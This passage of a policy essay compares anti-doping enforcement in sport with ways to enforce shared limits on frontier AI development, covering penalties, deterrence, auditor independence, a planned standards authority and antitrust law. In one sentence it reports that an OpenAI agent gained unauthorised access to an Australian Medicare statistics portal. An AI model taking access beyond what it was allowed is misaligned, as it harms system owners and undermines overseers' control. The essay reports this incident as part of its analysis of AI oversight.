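New Zealand's rules under the new edition, set out in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 10*, also vary the ban according to the reason for intentional use. The ban for intentionally using a specified substance is normally four years, but it falls to three if the athlete shows that the use was unrelated to sport performance.

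Strict liability would be easier to justify for an AI company than for an athlete, because waiting an extra month burdens a company much less than losing two or four years of a short career burdens an athlete. An authority could order the company whose grading program accidentally read its model's chain of thought to retrain the model, or to wait before using it, without deciding whether anyone was careless. It could reserve fines for negligence and intent.

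### What remains after the ban

Devine imagines a "Shameless Doper" who has served a four-year ban. He still has the coaches and doctors who organized his doping, and he announces that this time he will use a drug no test can detect. The Code would let him compete. Devine concludes that sports bodies should exclude people to protect future competitions, not to punish past doping. He argues that sanctions can't make athletes follow rules they can easily break undetected. He cites David Howman, a former head of WADA, who believes many athletes caught are "dopey dopers", who dope by accident or take too few precautions.

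In the simple model, a large enough penalty deters cheating as long as there is some chance of detection, so Devine's claim is too strong as a general rule. But an athlete has only one career to lose. If her chance of being caught is 5%, her loss from the penalty has to be 19 times her gain from cheating, and a ban may not be that large a loss. A company's losses are also limited, to what it owns.

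An athlete returning from a ban may also keep some of the physical benefit of doping. In experiments on mice, muscle exposed to steroids grew faster under heavy loads months after the drug was gone. It is uncertain how far this applies to people, but if it does, the advantage can last longer than the ban.

An AI company is even more likely to keep what it gained, so a fixed period of exclusion would be a poor fit. Devine's approach suggests keeping the company out until it meets certain conditions, such as giving evaluators full access to its records and showing that it has stopped using the forbidden model. Those conditions are easier to check than whether its executives have become trustworthy.

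### Penalties that already exist

The largest fines written specifically for developers of general-purpose AI models are in the European Union's AI Act. The Commission can fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which a sports body does not have to do. It must also send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and a contested case would probably take years.

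The AI Act doesn't limit the pace of training, so breaking a waiting period would not in itself justify a fine. The Commission could act if a developer gave it misleading information or refused it access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum fine for refusing is the same as for the underlying breach, so a company can't lower its maximum by obstructing the investigation. The Commission can also request that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it doesn't comply. That power concerns the European market, so it would do little about a model that a company used only inside its American offices.

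American state penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the attorney general has to bring a case in court. The Decoder describes both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency bills. They mainly require companies to publish and report safety information.

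California's law could still help enforce a shared restriction, because it penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If several companies wrote the same waiting period into their frameworks, breaking it could be illegal in California without any new legislation. But the companies could amend their frameworks, and a million-dollar penalty would hardly matter to them.

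People injured by an AI system can also sue its developer for damages. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with new safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but argues in his commentary on the essay that liability alone is not enough because "the incentives do not line up" (thezvi). Liability is particularly ill-suited to enforcing a shared restriction. A developer can break a waiting period without injuring anyone, and if an injury does follow, a court may decide the case long after the developer has used its head start.

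### Penalties that people could add

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, proposed civil penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, and a government power to block a dangerous model's deployment. In November Amodei extended the proposed blocking power to training, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, the plan would let an agency stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger, but the agency would have to follow a defined administrative process.

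How quickly such a block takes effect depends on that process. If the order applied immediately and the company could appeal only afterwards, as with an athlete's provisional suspension, it could stop a training run within days. If the agency had to hold a full hearing first, the run might finish before the hearing ended.

The table compares this power with seven other possible measures. None is an established penalty for breaking a shared restriction on AI. The timings are rough estimates that assume somebody has already proved the breach.

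| Measure | Who could impose it | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on training or release | A government agency, under a new law | Days to months | Pressure to lift the block |
| Loss of cloud service | The cloud provider, if its contract allows, or a government | Hours to days | Little effect on a company with its own data centres |
| Loss of new chips | A government or the chip maker | Months | The company's existing chips keep working |
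| Enforced delay | An agency, or an arbitrator named in the agreement | Days to weeks | The company keeps what it has learned |
| Deletion of the model | A regulator or court | Months to years | Hidden copies and retained knowledge |
| Forfeited bond | An arbitrator named in the agreement | Days to weeks | Companies may not deposit enough |
| Personal liability | Courts | Years | Hard to prove who decided what |
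| Release of rivals from the limit | The rivals, under the agreement | Immediately | Everyone speeds up |

Some of these penalties have precedents elsewhere. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had developed with its customers' pictures. American mining companies must post bonds that pay for restoring the land if they fail to do so. Personal liability has a precedent in the Volkswagen diesel fraud, for which American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison. Shareholders may barely notice a fine on the company, but the threat of prison gives whoever would have to approve a breach a much stronger reason to refuse.

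Stanford Law School's essay makes the opposite argument about sport, where punishment falls mostly on individuals. It argues that federations, teams and sponsors should share responsibility for the risks they create. East German doctors and coaches gave athletes steroids without telling them what the pills were, so banning those athletes would have left the people who ran the programme in place. Conversely, a penalty on an AI company may leave the responsible executives untouched. An AI regime would therefore probably need penalties for both companies and individuals.

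Cutting off cloud service would be fast, but large cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI developers, compete with them, or do both. A provider might be reluctant to cut off a company it partly owns, or too eager to cut off a rival.

Releasing rivals from the limit requires no authority. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company could commit to a speed limit, with an exception if keeping it would make the company fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The exception reassures a company that it won't have to keep to the limit while such a competitor overtakes it, but it also gives every company a reason to describe its competitors as reckless. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, in which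 case releasing all the others increases the risk.

### How much cheating a fine can deter

A fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion for a company that turned over $50 billion in the relevant year. The condition for a single breach gives the largest gain that this fine can deter.

| Detection probability | Largest gain deterred if the developer forfeits it | Largest gain deterred if it keeps it |
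|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.38 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 0.9 | $13.5 billion | $1.35 billion |

The right-hand column is more realistic for AI, since a fine doesn't take back what the developer learned. It is also somewhat generous, because the EU bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's sales triple every year, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's.

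Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the monetary value of a few months' lead. Amodei considers even a six-week lead substantial. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day he announced a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or they may have been reacting to something else, so the rise is weak evidence of what a lead is worth.

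Hot Air puts Anthropic's valuation when it went public in November at about $1.5 trillion. If an illegal head start raised the value of a company that size by 1%, the gain would be $15 billion, ten times the example fine of $1.5 billion. If the violation had a 50% chance of being detected and the gain couldn't be taken back, the penalty would have to be at least $30 billion. The 1% is only an illustration, but it would have to be far smaller for the example fine to be enough.

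### Paying in time

An enforced delay can be set as a penalty without working out what a lead is worth in money. Take again a successor that needs 120 days of research and a new model that doubles the speed of that research. The work takes 90 days if the company waits 60 days before using the model, and 60 days if it uses the model immediately, so a company that ignores the wait gains 30 days.

Delaying that company by 30 days would cancel its gain but wouldn't deter it, since it would lose nothing if caught and gain 30 days if not. To deter the breach, the delay has to be at least 60 days if the detection probability is 0.5, and 150 days if it is 0.2. This assumes that a day of delay later hurts the company as much as a day of lead now helps it. If the lead would grow over time, the delay has to be longer.

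Letting every rival skip the full 60-day wait would also cancel the offender's advantage, but nobody would have that time to examine new models. Enforcing a delay on the offender instead keeps the slower pace that the limit was meant to ensure. An authority would have to define the delay carefully, because if it covers only pretraining, the company can spend the time improving its existing model with reinforcement learning.

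A bond could support the delay. Each company would deposit $10 billion in advance and forfeit it if caught cheating. Even if a caught company keeps what it gained, the bond deters cheating for gains of up to $5 billion when the probability of detection is 0.5, and up to $2 billion when it is 0.2. An honest company gives up fairly little, because its deposit can earn interest. Since the money is already deposited, nobody has to collect it from an unwilling offender, although the company may still dispute the breach.

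### Companies too important to punish

In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle American charges that included failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money. Prosecutors agreed not to take the bank to trial if it kept to the terms of the settlement. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some institutions were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the economy.

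A government might hesitate to punish an AI company for similar reasons, especially if hospitals, banks and its own agencies relied on the company's models. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, so a severe penalty would also hurt many investors. National rivalry is another reason to hesitate. InfoCom notes that Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for milder rules. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and any American developer facing a block on its training could make the same argument.

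A developer that expects the authority to back down will discount the penalty. If the authority imposes a $10 billion penalty in only one of every ten proven breaches, the expected cost is $1 billion per proven breach, so a $1.5 billion fine that it always imposes is a stronger deterrent. The same reasoning counts against relying on extreme measures such as shutting a company down, even though they look strongest.

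Red Bull kept racing while it served its cut in aerodynamic testing, which made the penalty easier to impose but perhaps too lenient. An AI company could likewise keep serving customers with its current models while its next one was delayed as a penalty. If the companies agreed on the length of the delay before anyone broke the limit, the authority would also have less discretion to spare an important company.

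## Who tests, who judges and who pays them

Even if everyone agrees on a penalty in advance, somebody still has to find the breach and be willing to announce it. Before 1999, most sports federations and event organisers did their own testing, but a federation that catches its biggest star may lose sponsors, ticket sales and a world record. In the inspection game, such a federation loses little from a missed breach and may even gain from one.

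### Separate jobs in anti-doping

The Olympic movement and governments founded the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 1999 to coordinate anti-doping work. WADA writes the Code, accredits the laboratories and monitors whether others follow the rules, but it does little of the testing. *The Anti-Doping Dilemma* (Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker) describes it as more of a global standard-setter than a traditional regulator, because it relies on others to put the Code into practice. National agencies and international federations order the tests, and accredited laboratories analyse the samples. The agency or federation then brings any case before a panel. The athlete or WADA can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Switzerland, where each side usually picks one of the three arbitrators.

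The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private Swiss foundation. Athletes accept its Code by contract when they enter a federation's events, and a UNESCO convention commits governments to bringing their laws into line with it, as Stanford Law School explains. Sports organizations and governments each pay half of WADA's budget and fill half of the seats on its board.

An athlete can't choose her tester, and refusing a test is itself an offence. Many federations have handed their testing to the International Testing Agency, which opened in 2018. They still pay for its work, so the conflict of interest has weakened but not disappeared.

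### Russia's control of the laboratory

Separating these jobs does little good if one government controls the people who do them. In Russia, the national anti-doping agency collected samples and a Moscow laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency analysed them. When the laboratory found a banned drug, staff told the sports ministry, where an official decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory reported the sample as clean.

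At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, foreign experts were working in the laboratory, so the Russians needed another way to hide doping. Athletes supplied clean urine months beforehand. At night, staff passed the athletes' real samples through a hole in the wall to agents of the FSB, the Russian security service. The agents had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, which came back containing clean urine. About 100 incriminating samples disappeared, according to Patel and colleagues, and Russia won 13 gold medals.

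Insiders exposed the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA in 2010, but WADA then had no power to investigate. He and his wife Yuliya, a runner, took their evidence to German television in 2014. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the laboratory, left Russia and described the Sochi swaps to the New York Times in 2016. The law professor Richard McLaren then investigated for WADA and confirmed that the state was involved.

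Data from the Moscow laboratory later allowed anti-doping bodies to impose 302 sanctions on 291 athletes in 22 sports. WADA announced the end of that operation in April 2026, twelve years after the Sochi Olympics. The investigation was impressive, but the sanctions were less impressive as a deterrent because many of those athletes had presumably finished their careers.

WADA had approved the laboratory's methods and still received false results from it. An evaluator who sees only the records that an AI company prepares could be misled in the same way.

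### Bribery in world athletics

Lamine Diack led the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF, from 1999 to 2015. The federation ran its own biological passport programme, so its officials decided when a suspicious profile became a case. Diack and his associates took money from Russian athletes and stalled their cases, which let some of the athletes compete at the 2012 Olympics. The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova paid about €450,000 and got part of it back when she was banned anyway. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Diack of corruption and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended.

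The blood tests in athletics had worked, but a few officials could delay a doping case between the result and the charge without anyone outside noticing, and the scheme depended on them. In 2017 the sport gave its doping cases to a new Athletics Integrity Unit with a separate board, so the federation's president no longer controls them.

The AI companies' September accord has a similar gap because nobody outside a company would know if its board committee left an auditor's damaging report unanswered for six months.

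### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a national competition. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had eaten contaminated food, after investigators reported traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen. The agency didn't suspend the swimmers or announce the results. Several of them won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer.

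WADA could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport but decided not to. It later explained that the amounts were very small, and that some swimmers had tested positive, negative and positive again within days, which didn't look like deliberate doping. Pandemic restrictions prevented it from sending its own investigators, and its outside lawyers advised that an appeal would probably fail.

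The public learned of the case in April 2024 from the New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD. The US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA of letting China avoid the rules. Under strict liability, contaminated food can spare an athlete a ban, but it doesn't normally erase the breach or keep it secret. Small traces can also be what remains of a larger dose, and nobody had explained how a prescription drug got into the kitchen. Patel and colleagues point out that the Russian skater Kamila Valieva received a four-year ban for the same drug. Her case differed in an important way, because the Chinese athletes tested positive in a cluster at one competition, which makes a common source easier to believe.

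WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review its handling of the case. He found no sign that it had favoured China, and considered its decision not to appeal reasonable. Critics replied that WADA had chosen its own reviewer. His conclusion is still decent evidence against bribery or favouritism, but it doesn't settle whether the Chinese agency was right about the kitchen. No court tested that claim, because WADA was the only body in a good position to challenge it and decided not to.

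An AI regime would face the same risk if only one organization could challenge a finding that a company had kept the rules. Rival developers might need a right of appeal as well. They would have a strong incentive to use it, although some would probably use it to harass a competitor.

### A government that stopped paying

The dispute also cost WADA money. American lawmakers threatened to withhold the country's dues, and in August 2026 Patel and colleagues wrote that the United States had not paid since 2023. They put the US contribution at $3.7 million, or 8% of WADA's budget. Their source is a newspaper article from 2020, so the current share may differ. WADA has considered rules that could keep officials of non-compliant countries away from major events, and such a rule could embarrass American officials at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

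A funder that can leave can demand reforms, and the Americans had a legitimate reason to ask for some. But a government could use the same threat to press WADA to go easy on its athletes. WADA is partly protected because no single country provides most of its funding. AI evaluators are more vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because an evaluator that loses access to a company can no longer evaluate it.

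### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

The accord calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It does not define independence or require the auditor to publish anything. CNA reported that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor.

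The table compares this auditor with a drug tester and with METR, the nonprofit whose staff work inside Anthropic.

| | Drug tester | Auditor under the accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | An agency or federation | The company | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Governments and sport | Presumably the company | Donors |
| Who can end its access? | Nobody, without a penalty | The company | Anthropic |
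| What becomes public? | Normally the outcome of each case | Nothing has to | Findings, with limited redactions |
| Who acts on a finding? | A panel, with a right of appeal | The company's board committee | Anthropic |

METR's strongest claim to independence is its funding. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, and that in August it said it had raised $71 million in six months. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organizations connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give METR free access to their models for testing. Several of its staff used to work for those companies. David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration on technology, has criticised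 METR's links to people and investors connected to Anthropic.

Evaluators' shared background with developers probably matters less than a fee would, because former employees often know where to look for problems. METR's dependence on developers for access is more worrying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports a lopsided relationship between companies and evaluators, who work without a uniform set of rules.

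Evaluators may also lose their contacts inside a company. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from staff even when the evaluators' contracts stay the same.

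Most evaluators don't have METR's donors. Suppose a company pays an evaluator, whose future work for that company is worth V, and let r be the probability that reporting a breach ends the relationship. If the evaluator stays silent, the breach comes out anyway with probability k and costs it H in lost reputation. Looking only at money, it reports the breach if

kH > rV.

If V is $20 million and r is 0.5, reporting costs the evaluator $10 million on average. If H is $30 million and k is 0.2, staying silent costs it $6 million on average, so it loses less by staying silent. If the company had much less say over who evaluates it next, r might drop to 0.1. Reporting would then cost the evaluator $2 million on average, which is less than the cost of staying silent.

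### Assigning evaluators

One way to lower r is for an outside body to rate evaluators and assign them to companies. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories also cut their pollution.

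Gujarat had many auditors, and they measured something well defined. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even with plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An authority that could choose among only three or four qualified organizations would soon assign a company the same one again.

Anthropic proposed in June that the law should require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access. Anthropic said the duty to engage evaluators would go beyond existing California and New York law.

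Musk has suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals would have the skill to find problems and a reason to look hard for them. They would also have a reason to exaggerate their findings and to learn from what they saw, so rival testing would work better as an addition to independent testing than as a replacement.

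### What evaluators may publish, and who acts

OpenAI presents its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September and suspects it is backing away from that pledge.

The publication terms for Apollo Research, one of the four, are better than giving OpenAI a simple veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A careful reader could therefore often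 tell that something was missing without knowing what it was.

OpenAI can also drop an assessor it finds inconvenient without dismissing it, by not inviting it back after a four-month assignment like Apollo's. A short contract therefore raises r in the formula even if nobody makes a threat.

Publishing a finding also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitoring missed a dangerous behaviour, OpenAI would decide whether to stop using the model. American regulators can sometimes act indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that falsely claimed to have been independently audited. The FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September. It also plans to compel testimony from METR, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The FTC could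 then use its legal powers to act on what evaluators know, but companies may become more guarded with evaluators who might have to testify about them.

Australia plans a more direct approach, which would require frontier companies operating there to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. The government announced the plan on 10 November. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal for the country's Medicare statistics, and the government later called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. A new regulator would enforce the requirements with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has yet to draft the law, set a starting date or decide which companies it will cover.

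### The planned standards authority

The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each called for a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagree about how much power Washington should have over it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with other large AI companies.

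In late September this body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers.

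李 (2026) gives the fullest account of the authority's intended work in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relaying The Information's reporting. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's AI standards centre.

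The companies' model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A voluntary authority without government oversight would have none of this, and a company that disliked a decision could leave. The companies had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

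Some of the proposed appointments would also mix roles that anti-doping tries to separate. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. If Barnes were appointed, an authority that accredits auditors would take advice from the head of one of them. The list was provisional, and the working group had not yet contacted some of the people on it. The field has so few experts that some overlap may be hard to avoid, but Barnes could at least stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

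### Rules that only incumbents can afford

A common objection to all these plans is that they risk regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. AI Central argues that the four layers of the accord match what the signatories already have. If Congress later made them law, smaller companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download, would have to build the same apparatus from scratch. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new rules while asking for exemptions from antitrust law, and suggested that this could look like "moat digging".

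The usual way to spare small companies the cost of compliance is to exempt them, as Anthropic's proposal does with its thresholds for training compute and for revenue or research spending. That protects start-ups and university laboratories, but companies just above the thresholds would still be at a disadvantage to larger ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

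A levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer. At 0.1%, the smaller company would pay $500,000 and the larger one $50 million. An authority could pool the money and use it to pay the evaluators it assigned, which would also make them less dependent on the companies they assess. The levy wouldn't cover a company's internal costs, such as staff to run its controls.

There are also reasons to doubt that the accord was a scheme to shut out competitors. It imposes no duties on anyone who didn't sign it, and AI Central itself observes that the accord demands less than the companies had publicly requested. Some limits on the pace of AI, such as a capability ceiling, would hurt the leading company most. A company can sincerely want a safety rule and also profit from it, so a rule's effects are a better basis for judging it than its proposer's motives.

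The objection is stronger against the planned standards authority. Its founders would help decide which models count as frontier and who may audit them. Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. By then the founding companies might have written the rules without them. WADA limits this danger by giving half of its board seats to governments, which don't compete in sport. The standards authority could likewise give seats to governments and open-model developers before it adopts its first standard.

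## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to hold back

If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded a standards authority, they would be agreeing with rivals on how to run their businesses, which is the kind of agreement competition law exists to police. Few lawyers would object to a common form for reporting incidents, but an agreement on how fast to improve models could be illegal. A company that kept to the agreed limit to avoid penalties might then be sued for doing so.

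### What the Sherman Act condemns

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means that courts presume they are unreasonable and won't consider the reasons behind them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If three bakeries agree to bake at most 1,000 loaves a day each, they can't defend themselves by saying they wanted to reduce waste. Prosecutors can also treat such an agreement as a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

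Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. If the three bakeries shared the cost of designing a better oven, a court would consider whether customers were likely to get better or cheaper bread.

A joint slowdown resembles an agreement to limit output. AI subscribers pay for a service that improves every few months, and if developers agree to improve it more slowly, subscribers get less for their money. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. It says a judge would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company still set its own development timeline.

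The companies' obvious defence is that they are slowing down for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition is too dangerous for their industry.

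Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, allows that a court might treat frontier AI more leniently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the danger. Judges might find that difference persuasive, but a company's lawyers could hardly promise that they would.

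Felstead also describes a conflict between making a scheme lawful and making it effective. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. Commitments, notices to rivals, verification and consequences for defection all make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

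### Why sport gets a more lenient test

Sports bodies often limit what competitors may do, and American courts seldom condemn their rules outright. The leading case is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had restricted how many football games could be televised and allowed no college to appear more than six times in two years. When two universities sued, the Supreme Court acknowledged that limits on price and output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because some restraints are essential in sport "if the product is to be available at all". Two teams can't play a football match, for example, unless they agree on the number of players and who is eligible.

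The association still lost, because football needs a common rule on team size but not a cap on television appearances, and the cap raised prices and gave viewers fewer games. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again applied the rule of reason, which gives sports bodies a chance to justify their rules, but it unanimously struck down limits on education-related benefits for college athletes.

This reasoning applies poorly to AI. A sprinter can't hold a race alone, but OpenAI can train and sell a model without an agreement with Anthropic. Shared doping rules also protect the contest that spectators pay to see, while AI customers aren't paying for an even contest between developers.

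Companies could try to identify a product that does require cooperation, such as a joint certificate for models that have passed common tests. The certificate would need common rules to be meaningful, and a court might judge those rules under the rule of reason. They could include rules on what a test contains or how its results are handled. It is much harder to see why issuing a certificate would require the companies to limit how much AI they use in their own research.

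A bolder argument is that an unrestrained race might end in a catastrophe that destroys the market, so without a limit AI products may eventually cease to exist. If the premise is true, this is a good reason for a government to act. As a defence in court, however, it is very close to the argument that failed for the engineers.

### Anti-doping before the European court

European judges have considered anti-doping rules. In 1999 two long-distance swimmers, David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, tested positive for nandrolone after finishing first and second in a race in Brazil. They received four-year bans, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport later cut to two years. The swimmers complained to the European Commission that the threshold for nandrolone, 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine, was so low that innocent athletes could exceed it, for example by eating boar meat.

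The Commission rejected the swimmers' complaint, and a lower court agreed that anti-doping rules were purely sporting and fell outside competition law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court of Justice disagreed, because a ban stops a professional from earning a living and an unjustified one could therefore restrict competition. The Court considered whether the rules pursued a legitimate aim, and whether their restrictive effects were inherent in that aim and proportionate to it. The swimmers lost because they hadn't shown that the doping threshold or the penalties were excessive.

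That test looks more promising for AI than the American one because it gives weight to aims other than competition. Suppose evaluators need about 30 days to examine a new model. A 30-day waiting period with an exception for safety research would closely fit the aim of giving them that time. If the companies chose 90 days, they would have to justify the additional 60 days.

However, the Court of Justice held in its *European Superleague* judgment of December 2023 that this approach doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements, so the Commission could well put a joint slowdown in that category. The companies would then have to meet stricter conditions, showing that the agreement brings economic or technical benefits, that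 consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. A lower risk of catastrophe would also benefit consumers, but the companies would have to prove the reduction in risk with evidence that judges could assess.

### When car makers held back cleaner engines

A case from the car industry shows why authorities distrust rivals who hold back technology together. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to develop pollution controls jointly and install them only on dates they had all accepted, so that no company would gain by moving first. It also alleged that they had agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 model year. California then approved devices made by outside suppliers,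 and the car makers fitted their own for the 1966 model year. The defendants settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed to by both sides, which prohibited them from agreeing to delay such equipment.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three companies had technology that could do this by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, but between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel on one filling. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it reported the cartel. The case was separate from the one over Volkswagen's emissions-test software. The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation, such as standardizing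 the tank's filler neck, was acceptable.

Both agreements held back equipment that protected people from exhaust fumes, whereas pacing would hold back capabilities that may endanger people. However, a limit on AI's share of research would slow work on safeguards as well as capabilities unless it exempted safety research. Executives could also call a limit a safety measure when they mainly wanted to spend less on training.

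A useful check is whether members may do more for safety than the agreement requires. Suppose five developers agree to wait at least 14 days before using a new model in capability research. An agreement that protects the public would let one of them wait 60 days. If they also agreed that nobody would wait longer than 14 days, or advertise a longer wait to customers, they would be copying the German car makers, who treated the legal minimum as a maximum. Similarly, under European guidelines from 2023, industry standards on sustainability get favourable treatment only if, among other things, members remain free to adopt stricter ones.

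In the American case, outside suppliers offered exhaust controls that worked, so California could reject the claim that such devices were impossible. But if all the frontier developers told a government that some safeguard was technically impossible, few outsiders could contradict them. A limit is therefore easier to trust when its length and scope depend on evidence from evaluators the companies don't control.

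These distinctions are useful for deciding whether a limit deserves protection, but less useful as a defence in an American court, because a judge who treated the limit as illegal per se would not consider them.

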